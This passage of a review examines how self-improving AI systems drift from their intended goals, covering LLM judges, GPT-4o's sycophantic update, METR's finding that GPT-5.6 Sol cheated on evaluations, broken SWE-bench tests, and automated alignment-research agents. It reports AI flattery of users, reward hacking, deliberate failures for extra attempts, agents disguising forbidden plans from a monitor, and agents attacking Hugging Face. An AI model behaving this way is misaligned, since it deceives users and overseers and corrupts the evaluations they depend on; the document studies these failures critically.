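Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted errors without the comment and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B fixed under half without it and about four in five with it. With comments from 1,000 real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Simply stating that the answer was wrong raised Gemini's rate on planted errors by about three percentage points and Qwen's by ten.

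Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, often failed to pick the improved revision. It compared the two revisions of each answer and could declare a tie. The table covers only cases where the revision made with the comment fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge would always prefer the revision made with the comment.

| Model that revised the answer | Judge preferred the fixed version, planted errors | Judge preferred the fixed version, real conversations |
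|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 54% |

A system that trained on these verdicts would have received no credit for nearly half of the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash could fix only with help.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that writers and judges share mistakes. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error without the comment, compared with 72% of cases where it had needed the comment.

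However, the paper's title overstates its results. The judge chose the original answer over the faulty version about 97% of the time or more, so it could recognise most of the planted errors when the two answers differed in little else. Revision changes many things at once, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without the comment were more about style. The judge seems to have failed partly because it gave too much weight to polish.

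They speculate that user feedback contains information missing from the model's weights. This can be true of only a minority of the planted errors, since Gemini fixed most of them unaided. Real users may well have information that no model has, but the measurements on real conversations are less reliable. The automatic test of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

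### A model that checks its own arithmetic

If an answer can be checked with a short calculation, a model may not need the user to check it. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. Four numbers can be arranged into 7,680 expressions, so finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes only three operations.

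Researchers trained two base versions of Qwen3, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model judged in response to a second prompt whether it was correct, and this verdict served as the reward. Both models did better on new puzzles than models trained on a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to write wrong solutions that it then accepted. The verdicts' accuracy later recovered and stayed above one half, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

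He and colleagues classify this reward as external because it depends on a procedure rather than on confidence. But the model carries out the procedure itself, so the system would still be closed. They also mention an exact scoring program, which they presumably used to measure the results and to train a comparison model. If the program's scores had also entered the self-verification reward, the experiment would not test self-checking.

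The success contrasts with Tan and colleagues' experiment, in which a model that judged its own competition mathematics lost about half its accuracy. Checking an answer to such a problem can require solving it again, whereas checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic. Even on Countdown, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%. The designers of a closed system would have to find a suitable prompt before closing it.

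### Selection by survival

Events in an environment can select a model's training data without a judge. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs to free storage space in a network of simulated Linux machines. The programs ran, and the next version trained only on attempts that gained space, plus some older text to limit forgetting.

The experimenters followed three copies of the model through 13 versions. From version 6 on, the copies differed in which earlier rounds of data they trained on. The table gives the gigabytes of space gained per run in separate tests, with 95% intervals.

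| Rounds of data kept | Version 1 | Version 7 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.2 ± 2.3 | 20.2 ± 1.5 | 25.6 ± 0.9 |
| The three most recent | 5.7 ± 2.9 | 10.8 ± 5.0 | 14.9 ± 3.2 |
| The three most successful | 7.3 ± 0.5 | 17.1 ± 3.5 | 9.5 ± 2.2 |

The second copy threw away its older data and still improved, although replacing old data with generated data is a well-known cause of model collapse. It avoided collapse because every program had to work on the simulated machines before it could influence the next version. The paper calls this improvement indefinite, but the copy's results were almost flat from version 8 onwards.

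The comparison between the three ways of keeping data is weak because each was tested on only one copy, and copies evidently diverge by chance. At version 5, when all three copies were still following the same procedure, they were gaining 19.9, 10.3 and 14.7 gigabytes. All three also used the same selection, so comparing them cannot show how much the selection contributed.

The paper claims that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, but for an observer who wants a better programmer, freed storage is itself a proxy. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell slightly, from 77.6% to between 74.1% and 75.6%. In the training runs, the first copy's programs never worked at the first attempt from version 6 on. The experimenters believe that the models had learned to fail deliberately to get extra attempts, which they used for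 exploring. However, every step of a successful run received equal credit, including failed first attempts, so the training data may simply have taught the models to repeat those failures.

### Ranking the signals

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can learn from, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that systems have shown stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked signals. Developers seem to agree. Almost every new system in the survey that revises its own answers checks them against something outside the model, for example by running code or looking up a source, and papers on unaided self-correction have become rare. Unaided self-correction is still somewhat useful when the requirement is explicit and easy to check.

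The ranking is plausible but qualitative. The signals used also vary with the task. Proof checkers exist for formal mathematics, while people tend to rely on a model's own judgement where nothing better is available, so some of the advantage of proof checkers may come from the kind of task. The survey's evidence is also very recent, with 74% of the papers posted in 2026, and it includes work inside the leading companies only if they have published it.

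A signal's rank also does not determine whether it is good enough. KataGo learned from the rules of Go, which never score a game wrongly, but it lost to a weak adversary.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that people still choose the direction of AI research. Better verification would remove only part of the need for people, because someone or something must also decide which questions deserve an answer, and a proof checker can't help with that.

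## What deployed and production systems show

No deployed AI system is fully closed. People inspect what it does, and they can change its rewards, retrain it or withdraw it. Deployed systems therefore show how a proxy diverges from the observer's measure while people can still correct the system. These cases involve real users and larger models than most experiments do, but companies seldom change one thing at a time, which makes causes hard to isolate, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

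### A chatbot that learned to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations of it, which it gave.

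OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Other changes involved the model's memory of the user and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

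Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank answer on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

When w rises from 0.2 to 0.3, flattery still earns a lower reward than frankness, but at 0.4 it earns a higher one.

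Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results, and these users seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

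The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the reward also used. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers, who worked instead from OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, came closest to finding the fault.

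The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained, and by Sunday staff monitoring usage and feedback could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

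Users therefore probably contributed to the fault through their ratings, then helped expose it through their complaints. A rating records whether one answer pleased one person at that moment, while someone who complains about flattery is judging how the assistant behaves in general. A closed system could have learned from a stored file of the same ratings, but the complaints would never have reached it. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of each change's effect, so it is uncertain how much the ratings mattered.

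### Reward hacking in training and in tests

A programming agent can sometimes earn its reward without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that such reward hacking in production training can lead to emergent misalignment, misbehaviour well beyond what the training rewarded. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) and, as their title indicates, found some of it. They have released their code, data and trained models, so other researchers can check the result.

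Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

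METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

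| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes five attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rate suggests a time horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

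None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. It might have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated, so counting them as failures may understate its ability. Any cheating that METR missed would inflate the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

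METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI does not train its models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering, so they are under less pressure to conceal their intentions. If a company rewarded a model for reasoning that looked innocent, the reasoning would become another proxy. METR therefore warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

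The evaluation was only partly independent. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and had the right to review and approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but asks the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also investigated a hacking incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents did this to understand how the test's scorer worked.

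### Tests that reject correct work

A scoring program can also be wrong when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. A program then runs tests that the model cannot see, and the fix must pass all of them. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that is just as good may fail them.

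OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a closer review of 138 of the chosen problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required code details that a correct fix did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the problem description did not request. The remaining seven had other faults.

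For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", but the description does not mention that name. A programmer who fixes the fault correctly but chooses another name will fail the tests.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole set, so a programmer who solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A model this close to 83.6% can gain by knowing what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned an option that the tests required but the description did not, and placed it in roughly the right later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the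 description for some problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken. A separate review by engineers found 249.

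If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, the other 482 are sound. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 105 of them must have been on broken tasks. Some may have been incomplete fixes, because the engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little. Others may have been copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

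If developers used such tests as a reward, some correct fixes would get no reward and some incomplete ones would get the full reward. Rewarding incomplete fixes may be the more harmful error. In Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding the reward from right ones.

Every problem in SWE-bench Verified had passed expert review before use. Engineers found the remaining faults only by investigating why strong models kept failing the same problems. The designers of a closed system could review its tests just as carefully at the start and miss the same kind of fault, but they could not repair it later.

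### Agents that do alignment research

AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI systems, and other AI systems often judge the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic released a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (a different Chen from the author of the survey of 1,250 papers).

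Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

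closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

Raising a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one of the benchmarks. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

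The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The improvement did not carry over when the agents had only one visible benchmark to optimise, so using several proxies with different weaknesses evidently helped.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception they closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. They also note that the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

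The check for side effects was loose. The evaluator rejected a method only if the model's general ability fell by more than random error could explain, in practice roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning method for each of the ten faults lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed the check. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the methods improved the benchmarks without degrading capabilities. Chen and colleagues state more accurately in their appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

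A monitor also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, so it might have failed to recognise some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the attempts, because the model still tends to mention them in its reasoning.

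In a second experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. The measure was Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a model judges the conversation. For the small models, Petri tested the results but played no part in choosing the method. Here the search optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

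Anthropic has published the software for running the agents, and most of the benchmarks are public, so outsiders can repeat much of the work on open models. But Anthropic's own researchers ran the tests behind the published results, and Claude models did much of the judging.

### A company's measure of its own automation

Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development its models perform, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figure for February as less than 1%, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says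 Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. Anthropic found no area of its work at AL5.

Anthropic derived the figures from internal records such as Slack messages. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and a modest bias there would change the result considerably. Just over 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above. If Anthropic rated a fifth of the true AL3 work as AL4, the true AL4 share would be only about 10%, rather than the reported 26%. A constant bias would distort the reported increase less than the reported level, but a change in how Anthropic rates the work, or in what staff and agents record, could distort both.

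The scale is also provisional. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed it, calls its list of more than sixty research tasks a first attempt and used its own judgement to rate how automated they are. The index measures how people and models divide the labour, which is at best a proxy for progress, so a larger share of work led by AI does not show that the work is better.

Surveying the people who use the model would not necessarily settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review did not cover the 26% figure.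 Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems comparable to what its employees have.

People see little of what Anthropic's agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The company can still correct its agents, but correction depends heavily on automated monitors picking out the right cases.

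### What case reports cannot establish

Case reports do not show how often a proxy diverges from the observer's measure. The Business Times reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many systems the company examined and how thoroughly. The cases that become known are also unlikely to be typical. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when GPT-4o began to flatter them, so somebody was bound to notice, but a reward that slightly favoured long answers might go unnoticed for years.

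Establishing the cause is often just as hard. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The cases also don't show what a closed system would have done, because people intervened. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model after four days. With further training on the same rewards, the flattery might have grown, or it might have levelled off once the primary signal outweighed the users' ratings. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a copy on the April 2025 rewards without intervening, and have people score its answers without using those scores in training. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts describes such a run.
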